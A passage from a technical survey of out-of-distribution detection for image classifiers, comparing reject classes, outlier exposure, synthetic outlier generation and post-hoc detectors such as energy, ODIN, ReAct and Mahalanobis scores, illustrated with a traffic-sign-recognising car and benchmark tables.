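The methods differ in the score that the system compares with its threshold. Suppose a car encounters a stop sign of an unusual design, with p(in | x) = 0.6 and a 90% probability of "stop" if the sign is familiar. It also encounters a blurred speed limit sign, with p(in | x) = 0.7, that could equally be a 30 or an 80 (illustrative figures). The reject probabilities are 40% and 30%, so a system using them would reject the stop sign first. The highest known-class probabilities are 54% and 35%, so a system using those would reject the blurred sign first. Uniform output gives almost the same figures, 55% and 36%. The reject probability measures only novelty, while the other two scores combine novelty with ambiguity.

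Even a perfect p(in | x) depends on the mix of training images, so it is not the chance that a sign on the road is familiar. If a kind of image is three times as common among the known examples as among the reject examples, p(in | x) is 75% when training uses equal numbers of each and 60% when it uses twice as many reject examples. Adding reject examples in this way doesn't change the ranking of inputs by p(in | x), but the classifier will choose "reject" more often.

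To test the theory, Bitterwolf and colleagues trained each method with the same network design, schedule and reject examples. The reject examples were a large collection of ordinary photographs. The table shows false acceptance rates at a threshold that rejects 5% of familiar images.

| Method and score | CIFAR-10, average over seven kinds of unfamiliar image | CIFAR-10, similar photographs only | Average over five combinations of data |
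|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 53.0% | 60.4% | 60.8% |
| Uniform output | 15.2% | 54.1% | 19.5% |
| Reject class, reject probability | 18.8% | 72.0% | 19.3% |
| Reject class, highest known probability | 16.5% | 55.2% | 19.6% |
| Shared binary classifier alone | 19.6% | 77.5% | 18.9% |
| Shared binary classifier combined with class probabilities | 16.0% | 58.8% | 18.4% |

In the last column, all the methods with reject examples lie within about one percentage point of each other, and far below the ordinary classifier. Their accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly dropped, staying between 95.1% and 95.3%. Sharing weights with the binary classifier evidently helps, since training it as a separate network gave a worse average on CIFAR-10 (23.5%, against 19.6% for the shared version).

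The results in the middle column are less reassuring. These photographs come from a related set with different classes, such as pickup trucks where the known classes include cars and trucks. Every method accepted more than half of them. The reject probability and the binary classifier did worse than an ordinary classifier with no reject examples. Using the highest known probability brought the reject class back to about the level of uniform output, probably because the classifier splits its probability between "car" and "truck" when shown a pickup truck. Similar unknowns for the traffic-sign car would be a foreign speed limit or a new variant of a warning sign, which are among those it is most likely to meet.

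Bitterwolf and colleagues found no method that was best in every setting. When the situation is unknown, they recommend the highest known-class probability, from either a reject class or the shared combination, as the safest choice.

Their theory is compatible with Vernekar and colleagues' experiments. The quantity p(in | x) is defined only where known or reject examples can occur. When the reject examples covered the whole square, both losses had the same quantity to estimate, and both did well. When they lay only near the clouds, p(in | x) was undefined further out, and the result depended on how each network extrapolated.

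### Comparisons from 2024 to 2026

Later studies have not settled the matter. The most favourable to the reject class is *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026), which trained classifiers to recognise five conditions of apple leaves, four of them diseases. The reject examples were 1,600 assorted photographs, and the out-of-distribution test images were of cars, textures and flowers. The reject class had an AUROC of at least 99.9% on all three, while outlier exposure, using the same 1,600 photographs, had between 82.6% and 93.3%. At the threshold that accepts 95% of leaf images, outlier exposure accepted 85% of the flowers and the reject class accepted 0.1%.

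The two networks compared differed in more than the reject class. Shah's reject-class network used a separate yes-or-no output for each class instead of a softmax, and that change alone, without any reject examples, raised the AUROC on flowers from 41.5% to 79.4%. The networks also started from different weights. Shah treats the reject class as an upper bound and leaves it out of the ranking, arguing that labelled outliers are rarely available, but outlier exposure used the same outliers. A better reason for caution is that all the known images show apple leaves, so a network can do very well by learning to recognise a leaf. Traffic signs are harder because many unknown signs share the shapes and colours of known ones.

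By contrast, *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* (2026) found that the success of a reject class varied a great deal with the dataset and the underlying network. The study tested networks that must recognise an action in a video from one or five examples. It suggests that the reject class memorised the static scenery in its training videos instead of learning a general idea of an unknown action. Uniform-output training improved rejection and reduced accuracy on known actions by at most about 3%. A separate discriminator working on the network's internal features did best on every dataset.

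Bisgin and colleagues compared the losses on large photographs, using test classes with varying degrees of similarity to the known ones. Uniform-output training improved almost all the scoring methods they then applied. They gave the reject class balanced weights but left the uniform-output loss unweighted, so the weights may explain part of any difference between the two approaches. Most methods did well on the kinds of unknown they had been trained on and poorly on other kinds, especially in the harder tests.

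Uniform output also has drawbacks. *AOE* (2026) proves that the uniform target shrinks the differences between logits, an effect it calls over-softening. Some shrinkage is intended, but it becomes harmful if it spreads to inputs that the classifier should label. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), Li, Lu and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 classifier normally and another with outlier exposure, then tested both on images whose appearance had changed but whose labels had not. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy by more than 10%. In the car, the classifier could similarly misread or reject the foggy stop sign that it should tolerate under the specification. A reject class could do similar damage if the classifier assigns foggy signs to it, so developers should test either method on degraded images of known signs.

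Some designs combine the methods. *MARVEL* (2026) starts with classifiers that already have an extra class for OOD inputs and adds a binary output trained only to separate "in" from "out", on the grounds that competition among the known classes influences where the reject boundary falls. The binary output is a single layer on top of features the network already computes, so it adds little computation.

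All of these designs still depend on the reject examples, as Li and colleagues showed with a deliberately small test. They trained a network on two known classes, keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as reject examples, then tested it on the other classes in the same collection. The network rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did not reliably reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Li and colleagues consider an "anything else" class the most natural fix for a classifier that otherwise has no class for unknown inputs. However, they add that its examples must represent the inputs the system will encounter, which they consider unrealistic in autonomous driving because the unknowns are different each time.

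## Choosing the examples that train the reject class

No collection can include every unknown, so developers have to choose which kinds to prepare for and then find or make images of them. The traffic-sign car needs different examples for unknown sign types than for objects that aren't signs. A network can reject a hedge by its texture, but it has to detect small differences inside a red ring to reject a foreign speed-limit sign.

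### Photographs from outside the known classes

The most direct source of examples is photographs of things other than known signs. Developers can run the car's box-drawing step over recorded drives and keep the boxes that contain no known sign. These boxes show shop fronts, rear lights, the backs of signs and whatever else the step mistakes for signs, all taken with the car's own camera. Unknown sign types are harder to collect because a car driving in one country meets few of them. Developers can add pictures from other countries, but the network may then learn to recognise the camera that took them rather than the signs. Any such collection leaves out objects that the developers neither thought of nor drove past.

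Large unlabelled sets take less effort per image. In *Self-Supervised Learning for Generalizable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020) used Tiny Images, a set of 80 million small pictures, to train several reject outputs at once. They first trained an ordinary classifier, then continued with a mixture of known and unlabelled images. If the network's most probable class for an unlabelled image was one of the reject outputs, that output became the image's target. Otherwise they picked a reject output at random. The network could thus group the unlabelled images without anyone naming the groups. In operation, the system's score is the sum of the probabilities of all the reject outputs.

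With CIFAR-10 as the known data, a network with five reject outputs averaged an AUROC of 97.7% over five unfamiliar datasets, compared with 95.9% for outlier exposure. With ten reject outputs and CIFAR-100, a companion dataset with 100 classes, the average was 88.2%, compared with 81.4% for outlier exposure. The advantage was smaller when the unfamiliar photographs resembled the known ones. To catch 95% of CIFAR-100 images, the CIFAR-10 network had to reject 30.1% of CIFAR-10 images, slightly more than the 26.6% for outlier exposure.

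It is unclear how much of the gain comes from using several reject outputs. Mohseni and colleagues varied the number from 1 to 50 on CIFAR-10, and the AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, with 1 to 100 outputs, it was 5.4 points, which is hard to reconcile with their description of the effect as mild. They give only averages for these trials, so we cannot compare a single reject output with five.

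The choice of images mattered more. Replacing Tiny Images with a large set of pictures from ImageNet lowered the average AUROC from 97.4% to 90.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 88.2% to 85.0% on CIFAR-100. Blending the replacement pictures with known images recovered only about a percentage point. Both CIFAR sets are subsets of Tiny Images, so the original reject examples closely resembled the known data, even with the known images removed. For the car, a modest set of boxes from its own camera may therefore train the reject class better than millions of pictures from the web.

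### Mixtures of known images

Developers without any outside images can make reject examples from the training data. Zhao, Cao and Lin (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection by Cross-class Vicinity Distribution of In-distribution Data*, averaged ten randomly chosen training images pixel by pixel. They gave each mixture a complementary label, meaning a class it does not belong to, instead of assigning it to a reject class. They drew this label at random from the labels of the ten source images. The loss is −log(1 − p(y | x)), where y is the complementary label. If a mixture includes a stop sign and its complementary label is "stop", the loss is 2.3 when the network gives "stop" a probability of 90% and 0.1 when it gives 10%. Each example lowers the probability of only one class, but over many mixtures every class is used as a complementary label.

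Using mixed images as reject examples raised the average AUROC across eight unfamiliar datasets from 78.7% to 82.4% for CIFAR-10 and from 92.7% to 95.8% for house numbers. Accuracy on the known classes stayed close to that of the original network. Detection improved as more images went into each mixture, with little further gain by 20. A mixture of five images still looks much like one of them, so training the network to reject it lowers confidence in real members of that class. Zhao and colleagues also tried rotated training images as reject examples, which did worst because a rotated picture of a dog still shows a dog. For the car, rejecting rotated signs would contradict the specification, which requires it to tolerate tilted ones.

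Zhao and colleagues report that their mixtures beat outlier exposure, but they gave outlier exposure noisy copies of the training images instead of real outliers. Real outlier images probably work better than the mixtures. Zhao's and Mohseni's groups both tested house numbers and CIFAR-100 as unfamiliar datasets against CIFAR-10. The mixtures reached 98.2% on house numbers and 89.8% on CIFAR-100, while Mohseni and colleagues' reject outputs reached 99.2% and 93.8%. The networks differed, so this is only a rough comparison.

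Averaging images of ten traffic signs produces a blur of faint rings and triangles. Training the reject class on these averaged images may help a car's classifier reject badly smeared images, but the averaged images lack the crisp lettering and edges of an unknown sign.

### A generator that covers only part of the edge

Lee and colleagues proposed generating examples around the edge of the known data with a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator makes images and a second network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish them from real ones. They added a term that rewards the generator when the classifier's probabilities for its images are nearly uniform. Together, the two objectives should produce images that are close to the known classes but not in them.

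In Lee and colleagues' two-dimensional demonstration, the generated points followed the boundary of the known data. But Vernekar and colleagues noticed that the classifier had already trained on unfamiliar points near the known classes. The generator therefore only had to find regions already marked as unfamiliar. Developers who need the generator would not have such points.

Vernekar and colleagues therefore trained the generator and classifier together from the start, on the same two Gaussian clouds as in their other experiments. After much tuning, the generator produced points close to the clouds, but they covered only part of the edge and lacked variety. Training on them did little to improve detection. They suggest this is because the loss rewards points for lying where the classifier is uncertain but doesn't require them to surround the data. A generator can score well with every point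 on one side of a cloud, leaving the other sides uncovered. They expect the problem to be worse in higher dimensions.

### Points in the network's feature space

Another approach creates points in the feature space instead of using images. A point's features are the numbers that the last internal layer passes to the outputs. Virtual Outlier Synthesis (VOS) fits a Gaussian distribution to each class's features and samples points from its low-probability regions. According to *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), VOS tends to put some points inside the clusters of known classes, while those of a related method, NPOS, may bunch together.

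In *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026) choose both the direction and the distance more carefully. They start at the class centre and move in the directions in which the class's features vary least, since even a short move that way leaves the known data. They score how strange a point is along one direction by dividing its squared distance from the centre by the variance in that direction. The new points must score between the 95th and 99th percentiles of a set of held-back known examples. Suppose those percentiles are 9 and 16. If the variance is 0.04, the new points lie between √(9 × 0.04) = 0.6 and √(16 × 0.04) = 0.8 from the centre. In a direction with a variance of 1, they would lie 3 to 4 away.

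Karzanov and Detyniecki tested this on four tasks in which the unknowns resembled the known classes, such as unfamiliar breeds of dog. The average AUROC was 93.5%, compared with 86.2% for VOS and 84.6% without synthetic points. On one task, detecting defects in industrial objects, VOS lowered the AUROC from 94.9% to 80.4%.

Synthetic feature points take little compute to generate, but nobody can tell what one represents by looking at it. Training on them also never passes an unfamiliar image through the network's earlier layers. If those layers give a foreign speed limit sign almost the same features as a 30 sign, a synthetic point elsewhere in the feature space won't separate the two. Even Karzanov and Detyniecki's method accepted 73% of images of unfamiliar eye diseases at a threshold that rejects 5% of familiar images.

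### Images from diffusion models

Recent work mostly generates images with diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, usually following a text description. Dream-OOD picks improbable points in a feature space that matches the model's text input, and the model turns them into pictures. *BOOD* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) starts from real training images instead. It counts how many small changes to an image's features are needed to alter the classifier's decision, and keeps the images that need the fewest. It then pushes the features of those images across the decision boundary, continues for two more steps and generates a picture from the result.

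Liao and colleagues compared several kinds of synthetic example on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes. The false acceptance rates below are averages over several unfamiliar datasets, with the threshold set to reject 5% of familiar images.

| Reject examples | CIFAR-100: false acceptance | CIFAR-100: accuracy | ImageNet-100: false acceptance | ImageNet-100: accuracy |
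|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (highest probability as score) | 80.2% | 79.0% | 48.1% | 87.6% |
| GAN images | 87.4% | 70.1% | 85.4% | 79.5% |
| Feature points, VOS | 74.0% | 78.6% | 49.0% | 87.5% |
| Feature points, NPOS | 46.7% | 78.2% | 44.0% | 85.4% |
| Diffusion images, Dream-OOD | 40.3% | 78.9% | 38.8% | 87.5% |
| Diffusion images, BOOD | 10.7% | 78.0% | 35.4% | 87.9% |

The GAN images raised false acceptance on both datasets and lowered accuracy by eight or nine points, which fits Vernekar and colleagues' result in two dimensions. BOOD did far better on CIFAR-100, but was only slightly better than Dream-OOD on ImageNet-100.

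*GOOD* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a false acceptance rate of 17.7% on ImageNet-100, about half of BOOD's. The method uses the classifier to steer the diffusion model towards images that the classifier scores as unfamiliar. Most of the improvement over BOOD comes from a new detection score, whose weights depend on how the whole test set differs from the known data. No such test set is available in a car that has to classify one sign at a time. With an ordinary score the rate was 30.8%, still the lowest in the comparison but by a much smaller margin.

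Diffusion-generated images also fail to cover some kinds of unknown input. Dream-OOD and BOOD, which train on such images, wrongly accepted more than half of the close-up photographs of textures, while NPOS, which trains on feature points, accepted 9%. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the diffusion model rarely generating anything with similar features. The same problem is likely with any unknown that was rare in the diffusion model's own training data.

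None of these comparisons includes Mohseni and colleagues' reject outputs or Zhao and colleagues' mixtures. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, BOOD and Mohseni and colleagues' method were both tested on four unfamiliar datasets (house numbers, textures and two collections of scenes), where BOOD's average AUROC was 96.8% and Mohseni and colleagues' was 90.9%. Diffusion images therefore seem to work better on unknowns of these kinds, though the networks differed. The evidence for them is weaker on unknowns that resemble the known classes. On Karzanov and Detyniecki's four tasks, Dream-OOD averaged 85.8%, barely above the 84.6% without any synthetic examples, while a newer diffusion method, NCIS, reached 92.0%. Diffusion images also had mixed results against real photographs. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) reports a false acceptance rate on CIFAR-100 of 40.3% with 100,000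 Dream-OOD images and 54.3% with 300,000 real outliers, but the real outliers gave a slightly higher AUROC, 91.3% against 90.2%.

Language models can suggest which outlier images to generate. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) describes giving images of known classes to a model that accepts both images and text, and asking it for likely outliers. The suggestions stayed close to the images supplied, so they did not help with very different unknowns. For those, the method starts from text alone, generates images and feeds them back to the model for more detailed suggestions. *Beyond Raw Similarity* (2026) argues that such methods still depend heavily on the quality of the examples they use in place of real unknowns.

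Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) did the work closest to the traffic-sign car in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*. They got a list of 90 kinds of objects that would be unusual in a street from ChatGPT and used a diffusion model to paint them into real street scenes. They then trained an object detector, a network that draws boxes around objects and labels them, with one extra class for all of these unusual objects. It found 85% of the objects in a set of real road obstacles. The same detector trained without the painted objects found 26%, because a detector normally learns to treat unlabelled objects as background. A reject class in the car's classifier cannot help with an object that never gets a box.

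### When reject examples outnumber the known ones

Reject examples often far outnumber known ones, and a classifier trained with cross-entropy learns how common each class is as well as what it looks like. Suppose the car's developers have 40,000 images of known signs and 400,000 reject examples (illustrative figures). For an image too blurred to carry any information, the loss is lowest when the classifier gives "reject" a probability of 91%, because ten in eleven training images are rejects. The same bias affects every doubtful image, so the car rejects faded and half-hidden signs that it could have read.

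Sharma, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tailed Recognition Using Class-Balanced Experts*, faced an extreme case. They split a dataset of 1,000 classes among three networks according to how many images each class had, and each network had to reject the classes of the other two. The network for the rarest classes had 1,643 images of its own and over 114,000 to reject. They trained on only a sample of the reject examples, then corrected the reject logit:

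corrected logit = logit + ln(reject examples available / reject examples used)

In the car's case, the developers might train on only one in ten of their reject examples, so that training has 40,000 of each kind. Suppose the network gives a faded stop sign a logit of 2 for "stop" and 1 for "reject", with negligible values for the rest. The probability of "reject" is 1 / (1 + e) = 27%, so the car classifies the sign as a stop sign. The correction adds ln 10 ≈ 2.3 to the reject logit, which raises it to 3.3 and the probability of "reject" to 79%, so the car rejects the sign.

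The correction restores the effect of the full training set's class proportions, which sampling had removed. This is right if those proportions match the inputs in operation. For most reject sets they don't, because the size of the set depends on how many pictures somebody downloaded. A better correction uses the proportions expected on the road. If one boxed object in ten is unknown, the ratio of unknown objects to known signs is 1:9, compared with 1:1 in the sampled training set. The developers should then add ln(1/9) ≈ −2.2 to the reject logit, which lowers the probability of "reject" for the faded sign to 4%.

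These corrections matter when the car rejects an input only if "reject" is the most probable class. If the car compares the reject probability with a threshold, the developers can adjust the threshold instead.

Sampling reduces the variety of the training examples, and Sharma and colleagues note that reject classes are hard to fit because their members vary so much. Drawing a new sample for each pass through the data avoids most of this loss. Mohseni and colleagues did this with Tiny Images and used about 30% of the set over 100 passes.

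### Checks on the reject set

Developers should keep whole kinds of outlier out of training and test on those. Holding back random images isn't enough, because a network that has trained on 900 pictures of tyre advertisements will probably reject the next 100. For the car, they might hold back every sign from one country and every picture on the side of a lorry.

Ilyas and colleagues ran a check of this sort after finding that 20 of their 90 kinds of object also appeared in their test sets. Removing those 20 lowered their main detector's average precision by at most 1.5 points. (Average precision measures how well a detector finds, labels and boxes objects, out of 100.) As a control, they removed 20 kinds that were not in the test sets, and the score fell by up to half a point. The detector had evidently learned something more general than the list. A second detector lost about four points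 on one test set whichever set of 20 they removed, which suggests that its performance depended more on variety than on those particular objects.

The reject set must also be free of known objects. A collection of foreign signs will contain many stop signs, since much of the world uses the same red octagon, and training on them as rejects would teach the car to ignore stop signs. Generated examples can also contain known objects. When Ilyas and colleagues asked a diffusion model to replace a car with a penguin, it sometimes painted another car. They had a separate detector choose between the two labels and found 1,307 repainted cars. Restoring the originals raised the score for cars from 51.0 to 54.7. In a more extreme case, Liao and colleagues generated reject examples from the features of known images without first pushing them across the boundary, and the false acceptance rate on CIFAR-100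 was 99.6%.

For the traffic-sign car, developers can run the existing classifier on the reject set to find images that it confidently gives a known label. A person then has to check these images, because deleting them all automatically would also remove the unknown signs that fool the classifier, which are the most valuable examples in the set.

Finally, developers should measure how much accuracy each known class loses. In Ilyas and colleagues' main detector, the average score on known objects fell by 2 points, from 40.8 to 38.8. Cars lost only 1.2 points, while bicycles lost 3.5 and trailers 3.2. Bicycles and trailers are rare in the data, and painting over some of them had made them rarer. Using a quarter of the painted objects kept most of the ability to find unknown ones and lowered the score on known classes by only 0.4 points. A large loss on one rare warning sign could similarly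 go unnoticed in an average over 43 sign types, so developers should compare each type's result with its own requirement and count rejections of that type as misses.

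## Adding an out-of-distribution detector to a trained classifier

Training a reject class changes the classifier, so the developers have to test every sign type again. A detector can be added without changing the network's weights, so it also suits a classifier bought from a supplier. Detectors differ mainly in what they need access to. Some use only the logits, while others also need the last internal layer's features or the training images.

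### Two measures of a detector

Many of the earlier comparisons use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of familiar inputs accepted against the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted as the threshold changes. The area equals the share of familiar–unfamiliar pairs that the detector ranks correctly. Suppose three familiar signs score 9, 7 and 4, and two unfamiliar signs score 6 and 2, with higher scores meaning more familiar (illustrative figures). The familiar sign scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 83%.

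AUROC covers every threshold, including many that no car would use. The other common measure is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. Papers call it FPR95, for false positive rate, because they treat familiar inputs as the positives. In the illustrative set of 1,000 signs used earlier, the detector rejected exactly 5% of familiar signs, so its FPR95 is its false acceptance rate, 20%. The false acceptance rates below all use this threshold. A car that can reject no more than 1% of familiar signs will accept a larger share of unknown signs than these rates.

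### Scores that use the outputs

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, max pₖ, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline. It had an AUROC of 95% at distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes. It also reached 93% at separating the classifier's correct predictions from its mistakes, so it can help reject a misread 30 sign as well as an unknown sign. However, it accepts any input for which one class scores far above the others, no matter how strange the input is.

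Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, made two changes to this score. Their detector, ODIN, divides the logits by a temperature T before applying softmax:

S(x; T) = maxₖ exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

At a softmax temperature of T = 1, the score is the ordinary maximum probability, which depends mostly on the top class and its closest rivals. At T = 1,000, all K classes get nearly the same probability, and the score is approximately 1/K + (z_max − z_mean) / (KT), so it measures how far the top logit exceeds the average logit.

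ODIN also changes every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the score:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T))

Here ∇ₓ is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each pixel. The change to the image tends to raise the score more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, which widens the gap between their scores. With one CIFAR-10 network, the false acceptance rate on a set of unfamiliar photographs fell from 34.7% to 4.3%.

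Liang and colleagues chose T and ε using 1,000 other images from the same unfamiliar dataset. The car's developers have no such images of signs they failed to anticipate, although the paper reports that the choice of tuning images seems unimportant. ODIN also needs two forward passes through the network and one backward pass, so it takes roughly three times as much computing as the classifier alone.

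The energy score is cheaper. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, compute it directly from the logits:

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

A lower energy means a more familiar input. The full formula includes a temperature, usually set to 1. On CIFAR-10, using energy instead of the maximum probability lowered the average false acceptance rate over six unfamiliar datasets from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC rose by only one point, from 90.9% to 91.9%, and the AUROC on photographs of textures fell from 88.5% to 85.2%.

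### What the energy score keeps and softmax discards

Suppose a classifier with three classes produces the logits (10, 4, 4) for one image and (4, −2, −2) for another. In both cases the top logit is 6 higher than the other two.

| Score | Logits (10, 4, 4) | Logits (4, −2, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| ODIN score with T = 1,000, before changing pixels | 0.3347 | 0.3347 |
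| Energy | −10.0 | −4.0 |

The energies are −log(e¹⁰ + 2e⁴) ≈ −10.0 and −log(e⁴ + 2e⁻²) ≈ −4.0. A detector that rejects energies above −7 would accept the first image and reject the second, but no threshold on the maximum probability can separate them.

Liu and colleagues explain the difference between maximum probability and energy with the identity log max pₖ = E(x) + z_max. Adding the top logit cancels the overall level of the logits and leaves only the gaps between them. In one example from their paper, an in-distribution photograph and a house number had maximum probabilities of 1.00 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

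The overall level of the logits helps detect unfamiliar inputs only if familiar inputs produce larger logits. As *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) points out, adding the same number to all the logits for an input changes its energy but not the classifier's output, and so not the training loss. Two networks could therefore have identical predictions and training losses, yet rank the same inputs differently by energy. This leaves a gap in Liu and colleagues' argument that training lowers the energy of familiar inputs, so that energy reflects how common an input is.

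An energy-based detector can wrongly reject an input or wrongly accept one. A faded stop sign may produce weak features and logits like (4, −2, −2), so the detector rejects it even though the classifier reads it correctly and the specification requires the system to tolerate fading. An advertising board with bold red shapes may produce (10, 4, 4), so the detector accepts it.

*FEVER-OOD* (2024) examines another weakness in the last layer. If the car's network has 512 features and 43 outputs, the last layer multiplies the features by a 43 × 512 matrix, so at least 469 independent directions of change in the features have no effect on any logit. An unknown sign whose features differ from a stop sign's only in those directions gets the same energy and probabilities as the stop sign.

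How well the energy score detects out-of-distribution inputs depends on the network. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) tested it on 11 public classifiers for ImageNet-1k, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Its AUROC ranged from 52.5%, barely better than guessing, to 90.4%.

### Scores that use the internal features

Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, found that unfamiliar images often drive a few features far above their usual values, which can produce a large logit. Their remedy is to clip each feature hᵢ at a limit c and compute the logits from the result:

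h̄ᵢ = min(hᵢ, c), z = Wh̄ + b

W and b are the last layer's existing weights and biases. Suppose a feature that normally stays below 1 reaches 8 on an image of an advertising board, and its weight for "stop" is 0.9. Clipping the feature at 1 reduces its contribution to the "stop" logit from 7.2 to 0.9. The detector then calculates the energy as before.

Sun and colleagues set the clipping limit c so that 90% of feature values on familiar data fell below it. On ImageNet-1k, this reduced the average false acceptance rate of the energy score from 58.4% to 31.4% over four unfamiliar datasets. Setting c too low can make detection worse than not clipping at all, as the rate rose to 74.6% with c at the 65th percentile. Clipping at the 90th percentile also lowered classification accuracy from 75.1% to 73.8%, but the system can avoid this loss by using the unclipped features to choose the label. Lee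 and Kang found a much smaller reduction in false acceptance across 11 classifiers, from 63.4% to 58.2%, even though they used the test images to choose the best percentile for each classifier.

A Mahalanobis detector measures how far an input's features are from those of the known classes. The developers calculate the mean feature vector μ_c for each class c, and one covariance matrix Σ that describes how features vary around their class means. The score is the squared distance to the closest class:

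D(x) = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which familiar inputs vary a lot. If two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25, a deviation of 2 contributes 4/4 = 1 for the first feature and 4/0.25 = 16 for the second. The detector can therefore respond to feature changes that don't affect the logits.

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018), from the group that had proposed the confidence loss, tested this score on a CIFAR-10 network with house numbers as the unknowns. The false acceptance rate was 67.5% for the maximum probability and 45.5% for the plain Mahalanobis score. Combining scores from several layers and changing the pixels as ODIN does reduced it to 3.6%. Early layers often helped, since they respond to edges and textures that the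 final features may no longer distinguish. But the combination needs a weight for each layer, which the group fitted on validation images.

The original Mahalanobis score did badly on ImageNet-1k, where Sun and colleagues measured a false acceptance rate of 87.4%. A newer version, Mahalanobis++, is now among the strongest detectors. It first scales each feature vector to length one, so that only the vector's direction affects the score.

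Both versions assume that each class forms a cluster of roughly the same shape. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) drops this assumption. It also scales the features to length one, then measures the distance from the new input's vector to its k-th closest training image:

r_k(x) = ‖u − u₍ₖ₎‖, where u = h / ‖h‖

The distance is 0.35 if the k-th neighbour's vector is at an angle of 20° to the input's, and 1 if the angle is 60°. The detector still works when a class has several separate clusters, such as clean signs and snow-covered ones.

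The k-nearest-neighbour method requires storing the features of the training set. For 40,000 images with 512 features each, a full search takes about 20 million multiplications per input, compared with under 300,000 for a Mahalanobis score with 43 classes. The method can also fail on rare signs. Hodge and colleagues mention a sign type that appears in only a few training images. If k is 50 and the stored set contains 20 images of such a sign, the 50th neighbour always belongs to another class, and the detector may reject the sign even though the classifier identifies it correctly.

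### Detectors that look only at the image

Some detectors can run before the classifier. The simplest ones measure brightness, contrast or sharpness and reject an image whose values lie outside the range in the training data. They are quick and good at detecting a dirty lens but, like Hawkins's image clean-up step, they miss clear pictures of unknown signs.

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds it. If developers train it only on known signs, it should rebuild other images less accurately, so the score is the squared error between the image and its copy. However, a network that can copy edges and flat areas of colour may rebuild unknown signs just as well. Hendrycks and Gimpel added a component to their classifiers to rebuild the input, and used the quality of the reconstruction to detect abnormal inputs. This improved on the maximum probability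 in some tasks but not others.

A density model estimates p(x), the probability density of the image, and rejects images with a low value. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that densities from deep generative models are unreliable for this purpose. A plain image can get a high density because its pixels are easy to predict from their neighbours, so a blank white board may get a higher density than a real sign. One remedy is a likelihood ratio, log p(x) − log p_b(x), where p_b comes from a second model of general background patterns. The subtraction cancels much of what the two models have in common. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) shows that the ratio separates familiar from unfamiliar data better than the density alone.

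### Plainly different and closely similar unknowns

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026), the most extensive recent test, applied 21 detectors to eight ImageNet-1k classifiers. The table gives the best result of any detector for two of these classifiers, ResNet-50 and EVA02-L. ResNet-50 is relatively small and was trained only on ImageNet-1k, while EVA02-L is larger and was pretrained on much more data.

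| Unfamiliar images | ResNet-50, false acceptance | EVA02-L, false acceptance | EVA02-L, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants (iNaturalist) | 31.4% | 1.2% | 99.8% |
| Varied objects (OpenImage-O) | 44.9% | 5.8% | 98.8% |
| Objects checked by hand to exclude known classes (NINCO) | 59.4% | 16.9% | 96.7% |
| Other ImageNet classes (ImageNet-OOD) | 64.1% | 18.8% | 96.2% |
| Classes similar to known ones (SSB-hard) | 73.1% | 33.1% | 92.7% |
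| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 80.2% | 65.0% | 84.2% |

These figures are somewhat optimistic, because each cell shows the result for the detector that did best on that test set. Even so, the best combination of classifier and detector accepted 64.4% of the Fi-ImageNet-1k images.

Fi-ImageNet-1k contains 655 images from ImageNet-1k's validation set that were originally mislabelled. Rozumnyi and colleagues started with 2,597 images that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any of the 1,000 classes. They kept only those for which their annotators agreed on a definite label outside those classes. One is a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, that ImageNet labels as an electric ray. Slightly more than half show a close relative of the original class, such as another breed or species. The set is hard because it contains only images that the people who built ImageNet mislabelled. It is also small,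 but the standard error of each false acceptance rate is still below two percentage points, far too little to explain the gap.

The results also show why AUROC alone is not enough. On another difficult set, EVA02-L's best AUROC was 83.3%, about the same as on Fi-ImageNet-1k, but its best false acceptance rate was 48.2%, compared with 65.0% on Fi-ImageNet-1k.

The table compares the false acceptance rates of individual detectors, using Lee and Kang's results averaged over 11 ImageNet-1k classifiers and six CIFAR-100 classifiers. Lee and Kang follow a standard benchmark and divide the unfamiliar datasets into "near" ones, which resemble the known classes, and "far" ones.

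| Detector | ImageNet-1k, near | ImageNet-1k, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 73.2% | 53.6% | 78.9% | 83.6% |
| Energy | 73.4% | 56.7% | 78.2% | 81.9% |
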